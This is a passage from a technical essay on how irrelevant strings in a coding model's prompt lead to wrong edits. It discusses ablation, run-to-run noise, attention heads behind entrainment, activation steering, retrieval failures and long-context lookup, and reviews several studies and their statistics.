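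An ablation can also miss a distractor if it leaves the model's own earlier text in place. Suppose the model first writes a plan that says "default to acme-archive" and then makes the edit. If we delete the archive function but keep the plan, the model will probably make the same edit, because the plan still contains the string. ContextCite has this limitation. The simplest remedy is to delete the function and let the model start over. For long conversations with agents, *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an output back to an earlier message, then traces that message back in turn. Applied this way, ContextCite did better on every measure for all four models tested, but each step took 64 passes through the conversation.

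### When two copies back each other up

If the prompt contains `"acme-archive"` twice, deleting only one copy may have little effect on the edit. Yuan and colleagues measured this problem with three models that read page images, including GPT-6.1 Sol, and one that read text. Their documents repeated useful evidence rather than distractors, but the same reasoning applies to both.

One experiment used questions whose answer appeared in more than one place and that each model had answered correctly. When only the location that the benchmark listed as the source was covered, 76% to 94% of the answers stayed correct. When every known copy was covered, only 20% to 53% did. For 41% to 56% of the answers, then, covering the listed copy left the answer correct but covering every known copy made it wrong. Each model's figures come from only 25 to 32 questions, but the effect was large in all four models.

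ContextCite also worked poorly when a source appeared more than once. With another copy present, the listed source received about a third of its usual score, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. The copies together scored about as much as a single source normally would.

We can search the prompt for every copy of the string and change them all together. If that removes the error, we can restore the copies one at a time to see which are enough to cause it. An exact search works well for a distinctive string like `"acme-archive"`, but not for common values. Yuan and colleagues found that only a quarter of the pages picked out by matching key strings contained a real copy, because a number such as "41%" can refer to different things. An exact search would also miss a name that a program assembles from pieces, such as `"acme" + "-archive"`.

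If either copy alone is enough to cause the error, no combination of deletions can show which one the model relied on when both were present.

*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called RISE that measures only what a part of the prompt adds to the rest, so repeating a piece of text doesn't make it look more important. But under this definition, two exact copies both score zero, since each adds nothing when the other is present. Someone using RISE to find the source of `"acme-archive"` could therefore wrongly rule out both copies.

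### When the same prompt gives different edits

A wrong edit may disappear after a deletion simply because the model was run again. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its tokens, and many researchers set it to 0 so that the model always picks the most probable one. Even then, the output isn't fully repeatable.

In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (July 2026), Sam-Bodden reported running Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice at temperature 0 with identical prompts on 70 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 25 tasks the first time and 23 the second, but the outcome changed on six tasks, or about 9%. These figures imply that the second run failed four tasks the first had solved and solved two new ones.

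*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several kinds of hardware and found that they varied significantly between runs when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, but barely varied when they were near 0 or 1. In the invented example, the first tokens of the two answers had probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30, which are both in the noisy range.

A test that counts every change in the text can report effects where there are none. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 different versions of the code per experiment at temperature 0. All of them were correct, and they differed in things like variable names and comments.

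Testing a single wrong edit means running both the original and the altered prompt many times, at the temperature the coding tool normally uses. If the model made the error in 12 of 20 runs with the literal and 2 of 20 without it, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time. The original prompt needs repeated runs too because we noticed it after one error, and it may not produce that error often.

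To find out whether a kind of distractor matters in general, we need many tasks, each run with and without it. A paired test then looks only at the tasks whose outcome differs. Sam-Bodden compared prompts containing whole files with prompts that dropped most of the code around the places to be edited. Seven tasks succeeded only with the shorter prompts and one only with the whole files. If the extra code made no difference, each of these eight tasks would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 1 is

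2 × (1 + 8) / 2⁸ ≈ 7%.

This calculation is called the exact McNemar test. The result favors the shorter prompts, but Sam-Bodden doesn't claim a real difference. The shorter prompts also revealed where to edit, so even a clear result wouldn't have shown that the extra code was distracting.

Repeated runs don't make up for testing too few tasks. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) compared different ways of giving agents a repository's instruction file and found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs. But those runs covered only 17 tasks, and the researchers estimate that they would need about 120 tasks to show that any effect is smaller than 10 percentage points. Similarly, if an ablation covers only a few files and finds no effect, that is weak evidence that distractors are harmless.

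### When the search itself finds a culprit

Noise is a bigger problem when we look for a possible cause only after seeing the error. Someone might delete 20 parts of the prompt one at a time, find one deletion that fixes the edit, and conclude that the deleted part caused the error.

Sam-Bodden's figures give a rough idea of how often this would go wrong. Two of the 45 tasks that failed in the first run succeeded in the second, although nothing had changed. If each of 20 irrelevant deletions had the same 2-in-45 chance of appearing to fix the edit, at least one would do so about 60% of the time. In practice, these apparent fixes would occur mostly in edits that the model already gets right on some runs.

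A search like this is still a good way to find a suspect string, as long as we then test that string on new runs. Before starting them, we should write down which string we will change, what will replace it, how many runs we will do and what counts as the wrong edit. Sam-Bodden fixed the hypotheses and the choice of tasks before collecting any data, and the main prediction failed.

The swap works well for this second stage because a random flip could easily turn `"acme-archive"` into `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET` but would almost never produce `"blue-ledger"`. To check that the result isn't limited to one file, we can repeat the swap with other names in other projects.

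## Does attention explain the pull?

Changing the prompt can show that `"acme-archive"` caused a wrong edit, but not how the string got from the archive function to the gap after `bucket=`. The usual explanation is attention. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, only attention heads move information between positions, so at least one head must have carried information about the string forward. It is less clear whether a few identifiable heads move most of that information, or whether their activity makes the edit wrong.

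The attention explanation is that a head attends to the earlier token `"acme` while the model predicts the token after `bucket=`. The head copies information identifying `"acme` to the current position, which raises the logit of `"acme` as the next token.

Each head spreads its attention over the earlier tokens in weights that add up to 1, and its output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

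Here *a* is a token's weight and *v* is the information the head copies from it. The model adds the outputs of its heads to the position's residual stream, a running total, and computes the logits from the final total. Suppose a head gives `"acme` a weight of 0.3, and copying it with a weight of 1 would raise its logit by 10. If we ignore the effects of later layers, the head raises that logit by 3.

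### Induction heads and entrainment

Induction heads are the best-known heads that copy text. Suppose a file contains these two calls, and the model has to finish the second:

```python
client.put(bucket="acme-archive", name=report.name)
client.put(bucket=
```

At the second `bucket=`, an induction head attends to the token that followed the first `bucket=` and makes the model more likely to output that token, `"acme`. Induction heads do this even when the repeated text is nonsense. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a model that reads "Category 40 ids node struction" and then "Category 40 ids node" predicts "struction".

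The original upload example has no earlier `bucket=`, so there is no exact match for an induction head to use, but contextual entrainment can occur without one. The clearest evidence is the test in which the context was one random word. Nothing came before that word, so there was no pattern to complete, but its logit still rose by 4.

Induction and entrainment are harder to separate in the other contexts. "On the inside, bananas are white" and "They are" both have "are" just before the word in question, so induction heads could have helped to promote "white". Code repeats itself far more than these sentences do, with the same parameter names and calls appearing throughout a file. Both effects probably often promote the same string, so we can't tell from a single wrong edit which of them was responsible.

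### The search for entrainment heads

Niu and colleagues looked for the attention heads behind entrainment by component ablation, which means switching off part of a model and measuring how its output changes. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads. Testing them one at a time would miss heads that matter only in combination, and there are too many combinations to try. They therefore had the computer learn which heads to switch off.

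The method gives each head an adjustable number *l*. Written so that a larger *l* makes removal more likely, each training step draws

s = σ((l + noise) / τ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and τ controls how sharply. If *s* is above ½, the head's output becomes zero for that step. An on-off switch has no slope for the training procedure to follow, so the method uses the slope of *s* instead when it updates *l*. It adjusts all the *l*'s to minimise

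loss = (distractor's logit − correct token's logit) + λ × average of σ(l).

The first part rewards a bigger lead for the correct token. The second part penalizes switching off many heads, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The model's own parameters stay fixed.

For questions about capital cities, the search selected 36 heads, or 3.5% of the total. The table shows averages on questions the search had not used.

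| | Heads on, no context | Heads on, context | Heads off, no context | Heads off, context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distractor's logit | 8.75 | 12.99 | 7.87 | 8.01 |
| Correct token's logit | 19.51 | 20.68 | 19.49 | 21.21 |
| Logit margin | 10.76 | 7.69 | 11.62 | 13.20 |
| Distractor's rank | 1,756.7 | 37.5 | 1,707.3 | 1,289.6 |
| Correct token's rank | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The context raised the distractor's logit by 4.24 with the heads on and by only 0.14 with them off. This is strong evidence that the heads, as a group, are needed for the boost.

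The correct token came first in all four conditions, so this isn't evidence that the heads cause errors. Even with the heads on and the distractor in the prompt, the correct token's margin was 7.69, or odds of about 2,200 to 1.

The model came closer to an error on the question about Nigeria's capital that followed a false statement about Germany's. The correct token's logit was only 0.86 higher than Berlin's and 2.00 higher than Moscow's. With the heads turned off, these gaps grew to 7.54 and 7.79.

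Berlin was not in that prompt, so no head could have copied it. Perhaps some of the heads carried "Germany" forward and a later part of the model used it to retrieve the capital. The feed-forward network in each layer, which processes one position at a time, could do this. If so, attention is only part of the explanation for associations like `settings.ARCHIVE_BUCKET`.

### How definite are these heads?

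For capital cities, Niu and colleagues repeated the search for attention heads five times. Each run selected between 60 and 96 heads, compared with 36 in the main experiment. For any two runs, 32% to 55% of the heads selected by at least one were selected by both. Random choice would give about 3% to 5%, so the runs clearly did not select heads at random. But the two least similar runs, which selected 70 and 92 heads, shared only about 39.

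One reason may be that models have backup components, which take over when others are switched off. A search can then find several different sets of heads that work, and the 36 heads are one such set, not a complete list of the parts involved.

The researchers also report that removing the 36 heads did little harm to the model's other abilities, based on how often the right answer was among the model's top three or top ten tokens. But top-token accuracy fell from 72.0% to 54.5% when the model had to say which country a landmark is in, with no distractor in the prompt. For countries' languages, it rose from 37.0% to 60.3%.

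Niu and colleagues set these figures aside as unstable because some questions have several good answers, such as whether an apple is red or green. This reason is weaker for questions about landmarks, and in a code edit the model's first choice usually has to be right.

### Does each kind of fact have its own heads?

The search selected a different set of heads for each of the 15 kinds of fact, from 30 heads for countries' languages to 110 for companies' products. Niu and colleagues conclude that entrainment heads are specific to the task, but their results show some overlap. Removing the heads for capital cities increased the correct token's margin for all 14 other kinds of fact. For countries' largest cities, this worked almost as well as removing the heads selected for that kind of fact.

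Zheng and Shi (2026) argue in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* that the separate searches find many of the same heads. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 19 types of relation in four families: associations such as a country and its capital, attributes such as colour, parts and wholes, and categories. Every distractor was a true sentence of the same form as the question, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" placed before "The capital of China is".

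Each of their searches selected 80 heads. To compare the results, they defined

recovery = margin gained by switching off the heads ÷ margin lost to the distractor.

If the distractor cuts the margin by 3 and switching off the heads restores 1.5, recovery is 0.5. The analysis includes only the 1,722 of 2,280 cases in which the model favoured the right answer before the distractor was added and the distractor cut its margin by at least 0.5.

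| Heads switched off | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found on a relation from another family | 0.838 |
| Found on another relation in the same family | 0.956 |
| Found on the same relation | 1.404 |
| Found on a mixture of all 19 relations | 1.464 |
| Chosen at random | −0.091 |

The first figure would be close to zero if every relation had its own heads, and the first three would be about equal if all relations used the same heads. Instead, relations seem to share many heads, with some heads mattering more for particular relations. Heads from the same family had only a small advantage of 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.236) after adjusting for how easy each relation was to repair.

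One set of shared heads did about as well as 19 separate sets of specific heads, which matters more than the difference between 1.464 and 1.404. That difference doesn't show that shared heads work better. The specific heads did better on associations and on parts and wholes, while the shared heads did better on the other two families. The search for shared heads also ran for 650 steps instead of 450.

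On average, a relation's set contained 33 of the 80 shared heads, compared with about 6 expected by chance. Zheng and Shi add that 75 of the 80 appeared in at least one relation's set, but with 19 sets of 80 heads, chance alone would give about 63. Results for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

Some of the shared heads may be induction heads. In Zheng and Shi's prompts, the same word, such as "is" in the example about capitals, comes before both the distractor and the gap. An induction head would therefore promote the distractor ("Tokyo" in that example) whatever the relation. Repeating the test with a single random word as the context would help settle this.

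### What does recovery above 1 mean?

A recovery of 1 means that switching off the heads restored exactly the lead that the correct token lost to the distractor. At 1.464, the lead was larger than it had been without the distractor. If the heads only carried the distractor forward, switching them off could not raise the lead above its original level.

On average, the distractor cut the margin by 3.86, and switching off the shared heads raised it by 4.90. Part of the excess is unrelated to the distractor, because switching off the heads also raised the margin by about 1.0 in prompts without one. Subtracting that leaves a gain of 3.9, almost exactly the amount the distractor had removed. On this reading, the heads carry nearly all of the distractor's effect, and they also lower the correct answer's margin a little when there is no distractor.

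The figures from Niu and colleagues suggest another reason. The added sentence cut the margin by 3.07 with the heads on but raised it by 1.58 with them off. The increase may have occurred because a sentence about one capital makes it clearer that the answer should be another capital. Switching off the heads seems to have removed the sentence's harmful effect while leaving this helpful one.

Under either explanation, we can't read recovery as a share of the cause. Zheng and Shi also excluded the 80 shared heads and switched off the 80 next-best heads for each family, and recovery was still 0.959. Two sets with no heads in common can't be responsible for 146% and 96% of the same loss. Switching off either set can apparently offset the distractor, but that doesn't show how much each set contributed to the loss.

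Another problem is that both searches keep rewarding a bigger margin even after it has returned to its level without context. For questions about the colour of a fruit's inside, the average margin in Niu and colleagues' experiments was about 2.4 without context and 1.0 with it. Turning off the selected heads raised it to 11.2, so those heads must do much more than pass on the word "white".

Zheng and Shi also tried a gentler test. They replaced the shared heads' outputs at the answer position with the outputs from the same prompt without the distractor, instead of setting them to zero. This recovered 60.4% of the lost margin in 100 cases, compared with 6.5% for heads that the searches had rarely selected. The 60.4% is probably a better estimate of how much of the effect passes through these heads, because the method restores a normal state instead of creating an unusual one. It could still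 be too low, since they replaced outputs at only one position and the distractor could have influenced the answer through others.

The side effects depend heavily on which heads are switched off. Switching off the 80 heads identified using capital cities cut the model's top-three accuracy on stars' constellations from 85.6% to 41.7%, even with no distractor in the prompt. With the shared heads off, accuracy was 87.8%. But switching off the shared heads did hurt the model somewhat on a test that required it to use made-up word pairs from the prompt. The right answer was among its top ten tokens 61.0% of the time, down from 66.9%, although its first choice was right just as often. That may matter for code, where many of the names a model needs appear only in the prompt.

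### Attention weight is not causal effect

The formula for a head's output multiplies each token's attention weight by what the head copies from that token, so the brightest token in an attention heat map may not be the cause of the output. If a head gives a comma a weight of 0.6 but copies almost nothing from it, the comma has almost no effect. A weight of 0.1 on `"acme` could still raise that token's logit by 2 if copying it at full weight would raise it by 20.

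Researchers debated whether attention explains a model's predictions in 2019, before today's large models. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace found that they could often change the attention weights of small text classifiers drastically with almost no change in the predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that these alternative weights were chosen separately for each input, with the rest of the model held fixed, so a model might never produce them by itself. They argued that attention can still be informative, depending on what we want from an explanation. The head searches are compatible with both arguments, since they test heads by removing their outputs, not by reading their attention weights.

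A similar disagreement came up over how to shorten code before giving it to a model. An earlier tool, DietCode, kept the tokens and statements that received the most attention in CodeBERT, a small model. In *Natural Is the Best*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) object that attention depends on a model's design and training data, so different models could lead to different deletions from the same program. Their tool, SlimCode, instead deletes tokens according to their role in the program.

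The SlimCode tests covered code search and summarisation. Removing symbols such as brackets and operators, which made up 51% of the tokens, lowered CodeBERT's search score by only 2.8%, while removing variables, which made up 15%, lowered it by 12.5%. SlimCode beat DietCode by 9.5% on search and 5.2% on summaries, and ran 133 times as fast.

A year later, four of the same researchers helped build LeanCode, which uses attention again. In *LEANCODE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue that DietCode was wrong to average each token's attention over the whole dataset, because the same token can get a lot of attention in a function's first line and little in a condition. LeanCode averages separately for each kind of statement and uses the attention that feeds directly into the model's answer. It did up to 16% better than SlimCode on code search.

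Attention can help identify which tokens matter for a task, at least in these small models. That doesn't make it a good way to find distractors, because a tool that keeps the tokens with the most attention would also keep a distractor that receives a lot of it.

*Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* compares attention with causal effect in code more directly. It measures attention from two markers that introduce tests, `>>>` in Python and `#[test]` in Rust, to the first line of the function being tested. In five of seven open models with 1.6 to 7 billion parameters, attention to that line was 2.8 to 4.4 times as strong from the Python marker as from the Rust marker.

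The study then knocked out the markers' attention connections in four of the models and measured how much the predictions changed. In three, the effect was larger for Python, as were the attention weights, but the sizes of the differences didn't match. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the Python-to-Rust ratio was 3.5 for attention and 1,878 for the knockout. In StarCoder2, the Python marker had three times as much attention as the Rust marker, but the knockout changed the predictions about 70 times as much for Rust.

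This evidence against attention weights is weaker than it appears, because the two measurements came from different layers. In StarCoder2, attention was measured in layer 23 and the knockout was applied in layer 0. For each measurement, the study reports the layer with the largest difference between the languages, which tends to exaggerate the ratios.

The study also multiplied the attention from the Rust marker to the function by factors from 0.5 to 9, and the predictions changed by about the same amount whatever the factor. In StarCoder2, where this attention averages 2.4%, a factor of 9 would raise it to about 18%, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that attention weight measures influence. However, none of these experiments involved distractors, and the comparison between markers is also a comparison between languages.

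One of the seven models, RWKV-6, has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a running summary of the text. Blocking what the markers added to that summary changed the model's predictions about twice as much for Python as for Rust, though the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Earlier text can evidently influence a model's output without attention if the model has another way to carry it forward.

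### When the model still has the right answer

An irrelevant name could also do harm after attention has gathered the right information, if the model then fails to use it. Lucchetti and Guha (2025) report evidence for this in *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*. They asked five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to fill in a variable's type, such as `str` for text, in real Python and TypeScript programs.

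The researchers started with types that a model predicted correctly. They renamed variables or types, or deleted other type annotations, until the model got them wrong. None of these edits changed the correct type. In one program, the right answer was `dict`, Python's type for a table of keys and values. Renaming the variable from `config` to `__tmp0` made the model write `Repository`.

The paper calls `Repository` a hallucination, but the model may have taken it from `RepositoryBackend`, the class that the surrounding class is built on. It may have done so because it had lost the helpful clue in `config`. If so, a distractor that was harmless at first determined the output once the evidence for the right answer got weaker.

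To repair such errors, Lucchetti and Guha compared the model's internal activations on the original and edited programs, at the last position before the type. They averaged the difference over many pairs:

v = average of (activation on the original − activation on the edited version).

They then added this vector to five neighbouring layers while the model worked on new programs that it had got wrong. Steering worked best in the later middle layers. Across all kinds of edits, it corrected 50% to 60% of the errors in TypeScript, depending on the model, and up to 80% when the edits only renamed types. Random vectors did much worse, so the gains did not come just from disturbing the model and getting a second try. Putting two solved examples in the prompt also helped much less than steering.

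The vector was the same for every program, and no single type dominated the examples used to build it, so it couldn't have supplied the fact that this particular variable was a `dict`. The model must have got that from the program, which suggests that the edits had not destroyed the information it needed. Vectors built from TypeScript worked almost as well on Python, so they probably carried something general, such as the fact that the task was to infer a type. In an earlier version of the paper, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) propose that the edits stopped the model from recognising the task.

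This doesn't rule out attention as the explanation. Steering in the middle layers changes what the heads in later layers attend to, so the vector may have worked by making those heads attend to the right part of the program again. The experiment does show that a model can give a wrong answer after an irrelevant edit even when it can still find the right one.

Steering worked less well when the wrong answer was only imprecise. Models often gave an acceptable but imprecise type, such as `dict` where the programmer had written `Config`, and the vector seldom made those answers more precise.

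### Switching off heads in a code model

Neither of the searches for entrainment heads used code. In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) switched off heads while models completed real Java files, but they weren't studying distraction. They used StarCoder2 models with 3, 7 and 15 billion parameters and gave them 256 tokens of context.

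They first treated each head's attention weights as an image, grouped similar images, and tried to predict from the groups whether a completion was correct. The predictions were right about 70% of the time for line endings in the largest model, but only 55% to 60% of the time for identifiers and string literals, where guessing would be right half the time. Attention patterns were therefore a weak predictor of mistakes on the kinds of token that matter most in the upload example.

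Katzy and colleagues next switched off the attention heads that had been most useful for these predictions. They tested 1,000 completions the model had got right and 1,000 it had got wrong. For line endings, switching off a few heads produced a net gain of up to 271 correct completions. For string literals, the largest gain was 112.

Accuracy improved whether Katzy and colleagues removed heads whose patterns pointed to a wrong answer or heads whose patterns pointed to a right one. A gain from removing a head is therefore weak evidence that the head was carrying a distractor. They suspect that several groups of components compete to produce the answer, and that removing a few heads settles which group produces it.

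In the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 720 attention heads, removing 100 to 200 of the selected heads made every correct string literal wrong and corrected none of the wrong ones. Removing random heads caused a more gradual decline.

A better test of the attention explanation would combine the swap from the previous section with Zheng and Shi's gentler method. We would run the upload prompt once with `"acme-archive"` and once with `"blue-ledger"`, saving the suspected heads' outputs from the `"blue-ledger"` run. Then we would repeat the `"acme-archive"` run, replacing those heads' outputs with the saved ones. If these heads carry the literal's identity, the model should write `"blue-ledger"`, even though that string isn't in the prompt. Setting the heads' outputs to zero can't produce such a specific result, and a general improvement in the model's accuracy couldn't explain it.

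## Is the error a failure to find the right code?

Attention can only move information that is already in the prompt. Many coding tools use a search step, called retrieval, to select what goes into the prompt, and this step can pick the wrong code before the model writes anything. In-prompt lookup fails, by contrast, when the prompt contains the right code but the model uses another part of the prompt.

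Either could produce the wrong bucket. Suppose the archive function and the settings are in other files, and the user asks for "the upload bucket from our settings" without naming it. The search then has to find this line:

```python
UPLOAD_BUCKET = "acme-uploads"
```

If the search returns only the archive function, the model sees only the wrong bucket name. If the search returns both functions and the model still writes `"acme-archive"`, the error is in the lookup, since the search worked.

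### How shared words mislead a search

A simple search ranks each piece of code by the words it shares with the code the user is editing. One common score, Jaccard similarity, is

number of distinct words in both ÷ number of distinct words in either.

If we count each whole name as one word, `save_upload` contains eight: `def`, `save_upload`, `client`, `file`, `bucket`, `put`, `name` and `read`. The archive function contains six. The two functions share `def` and `client`, so the archive function scores 2/12, or 0.17. The settings line scores zero, because `UPLOAD_BUCKET` is a different word from both `bucket` and `save_upload`. The search therefore ranks the archive function first because of two words unrelated to the request. If it split names at underscores and hyphens and ignored capitals, the settings line would score higher, at 0.18 to 0.14.

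*Better Call Grep* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a real case of this kind. A developer was about to call `draw()` on a deck of cards, so the model needed the definition of the class `Deck`. An existing search tool ranked unrelated logging code first and a truncated version of the definition ninth. Class definitions often share few words with the code that uses them, so a search based on overall similarity tends to miss them.

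Searching for the exact name works better. In Wang and colleagues' method, a model reads the code before the cursor and writes roughly ten keyword searches. The tool ranks the matches by Jaccard similarity and puts the top ten in the prompt. The table shows how often DeepSeek-V3.2 then exactly reproduced the developer's code in completions that depend on another file.

| Code from other files | Python | Java |
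|---|---|---|
| None | 15.6% | 22.5% |
| Chosen by overall word similarity | 25.0% | 29.6% |
| Chosen by keyword search | 38.6% | 41.7% |
| Keyword search with better ranking and no duplicates | 42.3% | 43.2% |

In a sample of 381 searches, 41% were for a method name, 36% for a class name and 18% for a variable name. Evidently, shared identifiers are usually a good guide to relevant code.

A keyword search for common names such as `init`, `config` or `run` matches code all over a repository, and pieces with many common words can push the right code out of the top ten results. Wang and colleagues examined 643 completions that failed with their keyword search but succeeded with another method. In 72% of the Python cases and 75% of the Java cases, the completion failed even though the keyword search had found the code that the other method used.

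Repeated code that filled up the prompt apparently did more harm than irrelevant matches on common names. When the researchers switched to a ranking that gives common words less weight, Python accuracy rose only from 38.6% to 39.1%. Merging duplicate and overlapping pieces raised it to 41.9%. These figures measure only whether the completion was right, not how often the model copied something from an irrelevant match.

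A search can also find part of what the model needs and miss the rest. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, used questions that each required two to four facts from different news articles. The top ten search results contained at least one needed fact for 82% of questions, but all of them for only 19%. GPT-5 answered 60% of the questions correctly from the search results, and 86% when the prompt held all the right articles along with 20 irrelevant ones. Most of its errors with search results therefore probably came from missing facts rather than irrelevant text.

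### Old code in place of current code

When a search returns the wrong code, the model may make an error because that code misleads it or because it lacks the right code. *When Retrieval Hurts Code Completion* tried to separate these two causes using 17 functions from five Python projects. Each function's signature, the list of parameters it accepts, had changed between one commit and the next. For example, `_nullpager` had gone from three parameters to two.

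The models had to complete a short function that called the changed function. The prompt contained the current version of the changed function, the old version, neither, or both in either order, and did not indicate which version was current. The table shows how many of the 17 completions called the changed function in the obsolete way.

| Version in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4.1 mini |
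|---|---|---|
| Current only | 0 | 0 |
| Old only | 15 | 13 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both, current first | 4 | 5 |
| Both, old first | 4 | 5 |

Qwen got all 17 calls right when given only the current version and none when given only the old one. GPT-4.1 mini got 15 right with the current version and one with the old. Most of the obsolete calls left out an argument that the current version requires.

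The prompts with neither version help show whether the old code misled the models or merely failed to help them. If it merely failed to help, the models should have made the same mistakes with it as without any retrieved code. They failed about as often without retrieved code, when each model got only one call right, but none of those failures matched the old signature. The old code therefore had little effect on how many calls were wrong but a large effect on what the wrong calls looked like. This matters because a reviewer is more likely to miss a call that was correct one commit ago than a call to a function that never existed.

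The comparison is weaker than it looks, though. In the study's worked example, the task tells the model to call "the repository helper shown in the retrieved context" without naming the function. A model that sees no retrieved code is unlikely to write an obsolete call to that function, because it doesn't know the name. A better baseline would give the model the function's name but not its definition.

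The study also argues that the models weren't just copying whatever they saw, because they made no obsolete calls when they had only the current version. But a model that always copied the retrieved signature would also have made none, since there was no old signature to copy.

Adding the current version removed most of the obsolete calls, which suggests that the main problem was that the current version had been missing. The four or five obsolete calls that remained are better evidence of distraction, since neither model made any when the old version was absent. But if all the changed outcomes go in one direction, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 12.5% for four and 6% for five, so chance could explain either result. Nothing marked the current version as current, so choosing the old one wasn't unreasonable. It's more surprising that the models chose the old one in under a third of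 cases. Perhaps the parameters of the function they were completing helped them identify the current version.

The order of the two versions made no difference to the totals. In a preliminary run it had seemed to matter for GPT-4.1 mini, by 17.6 percentage points, or three functions. Before submitting the paper, the researchers audited the whole prompt and found that the labels on the retrieved code contained words that could reveal which version was old. They replaced these with neutral labels such as `ctx-sig-001-a`, assigned so that neither letter consistently marked the current version, and ran everything again. The order effect disappeared, but the main result stayed the same. When the models had only old code, they produced 28 obsolete calls out of 34 in both runs.

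With only 17 functions, the 95% confidence intervals for the share of obsolete calls with old code alone are wide, at 66% to 97% for Qwen and 53% to 90% for GPT-4.1 mini. Qwen's perfect score with current code was partly guaranteed, because the researchers had dropped two functions that it couldn't call correctly even with that code. With those two restored, it made obsolete calls for 15 of 19 functions when given old code alone. Both models are now far behind the best ones.

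Old code is also misleading in a way that most distractors aren't, because it has the right name, comes from the right project and was once correct. We shouldn't expect an unrelated bucket name to do as much damage, particularly when the user has named the right one. In the researchers' earlier pilot tests, strong models mostly followed the request when it named the intended library or version, and treated the retrieved code as advice.

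### Irrelevant earlier edits

In next-edit prediction, the developer's own recent edits can mislead a model in the same way as bad search results. Liu, Cai and colleagues objected in *CoEdPilot* (2024) that existing tools treated all earlier edits as relevant to the next one. They trained small models to select the relevant edits, based on whether the code to be edited depended on the earlier edit and how similar and close together the two pieces of code were.

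On JavaScript projects, the edit generator exactly reproduced the developer's edit 41.8% of the time when given selected earlier edits and 18.9% when given random ones. With random edits, the model that located the next edit found 72.4% of the right lines instead of 83.9%. Liu and colleagues explain that random edits can break the pattern the model would otherwise continue.

That may be right, but random selection also leaves out useful edits. The experiment didn't test the models without earlier edits, so it can't show whether irrelevant edits misled them or just took the place of useful ones. The random edits also came from the same commit as the target, so some were probably relevant. The result is mainly of historical interest, since the models were small and trained for one task.

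### When the right code is already in the prompt

Models can fail to use code in a long prompt even when nothing in it misleads them. *Sense and Sensitivity* surrounded a function with unrelated ones, and most of the ten models it tested could repeat the whole function word for word wherever it appeared. Single lines were harder. With 80 other functions in the prompt, accuracy fell by as much as 36% as the function moved from the ends toward the middle, although GPT-4.1 and two other models remained stable.

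The models also had to predict what a function would return. In one task the function filled a list using lines like these, in random order:

```python
arr[0] = x - 43
arr[2] = x - 65
arr[1] = x + 88
```

The numbers follow no pattern, so a model has to read every line. For the larger models other than GPT-4.1, accuracy fell by up to 54 percentage points on average when the function was in a bad position. GPT-4.1 was nearly perfect with two-digit numbers but lost up to 31 points with four-digit ones. How well a model could repeat code had little connection to how well it could use it. A model might therefore be able to quote the line that sets `UPLOAD_BUCKET` and still not use it in the edit.

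The study counted only exact matches as correct, so these failures don't show that the models picked up a wrong item from somewhere else. It also left out models that reason before they answer.

Shared words affect how a model finds information in its prompt much as they affect a search. A standard test hides one sentence in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NOLIMA*, point out that models can often find the sentence by matching its words to the question's, so they wrote questions that don't allow this. For example, the sentence "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum" answers the question "Which character has been to Helsinki?", but only for a model that knows the museum is in Helsinki. GPT-4o's accuracy on these questions fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens. Longer texts reduced accuracy much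 less when the question repeated the sentence's words.

The same kind of match can also mislead a model. Modarressi and colleagues added a sentence that shared a word with the question but didn't help answer it, such as a mention of Helsinki in a newspaper. GPT-4o kept at least 85% of its short-text score up to 8,000 tokens without the added sentence, but only up to 1,000 tokens with it. In the upload example, a request for "Acme's upload bucket" might have a similar effect, because "Acme" matches `"acme-archive"` and not `settings.UPLOAD_BUCKET`.

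Some of the difficulty with long texts may come from the knowledge these questions require. Hong, Troynikov and Huber noted in *Context Rot* (2025) that 72% of the NoLiMa pairs need outside facts, such as the location of a museum. They wrote pairs of questions and sentences that differed mainly in how closely the two matched in meaning, and tested 18 models. As the texts got longer, accuracy still fell faster for pairs with weaker matches.

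They also compared distractors with text that was merely irrelevant. The question was "What was the best writing advice I got from my college classmate?", and the answer was to write every week. One distractor gave the best advice from a college professor, and another gave the classmate's worst advice. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew with the length of the text. Two of the four appeared in wrong answers more often than the others. The GPT models gave confident wrong answers most often, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 tended to reply that they couldn't find the answer.

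This is good evidence that models sometimes look up the wrong item, because the wrong answers can be traced to particular sentences. Like the professor's advice, `"acme-archive"` is the right kind of thing but belongs to someone else. Hong and colleagues work for Chroma, which sells a search database and so benefits if customers believe that long prompts work badly. But they published their code, and their main finding agrees with NoLiMa's, so I wouldn't dismiss it for that reason.

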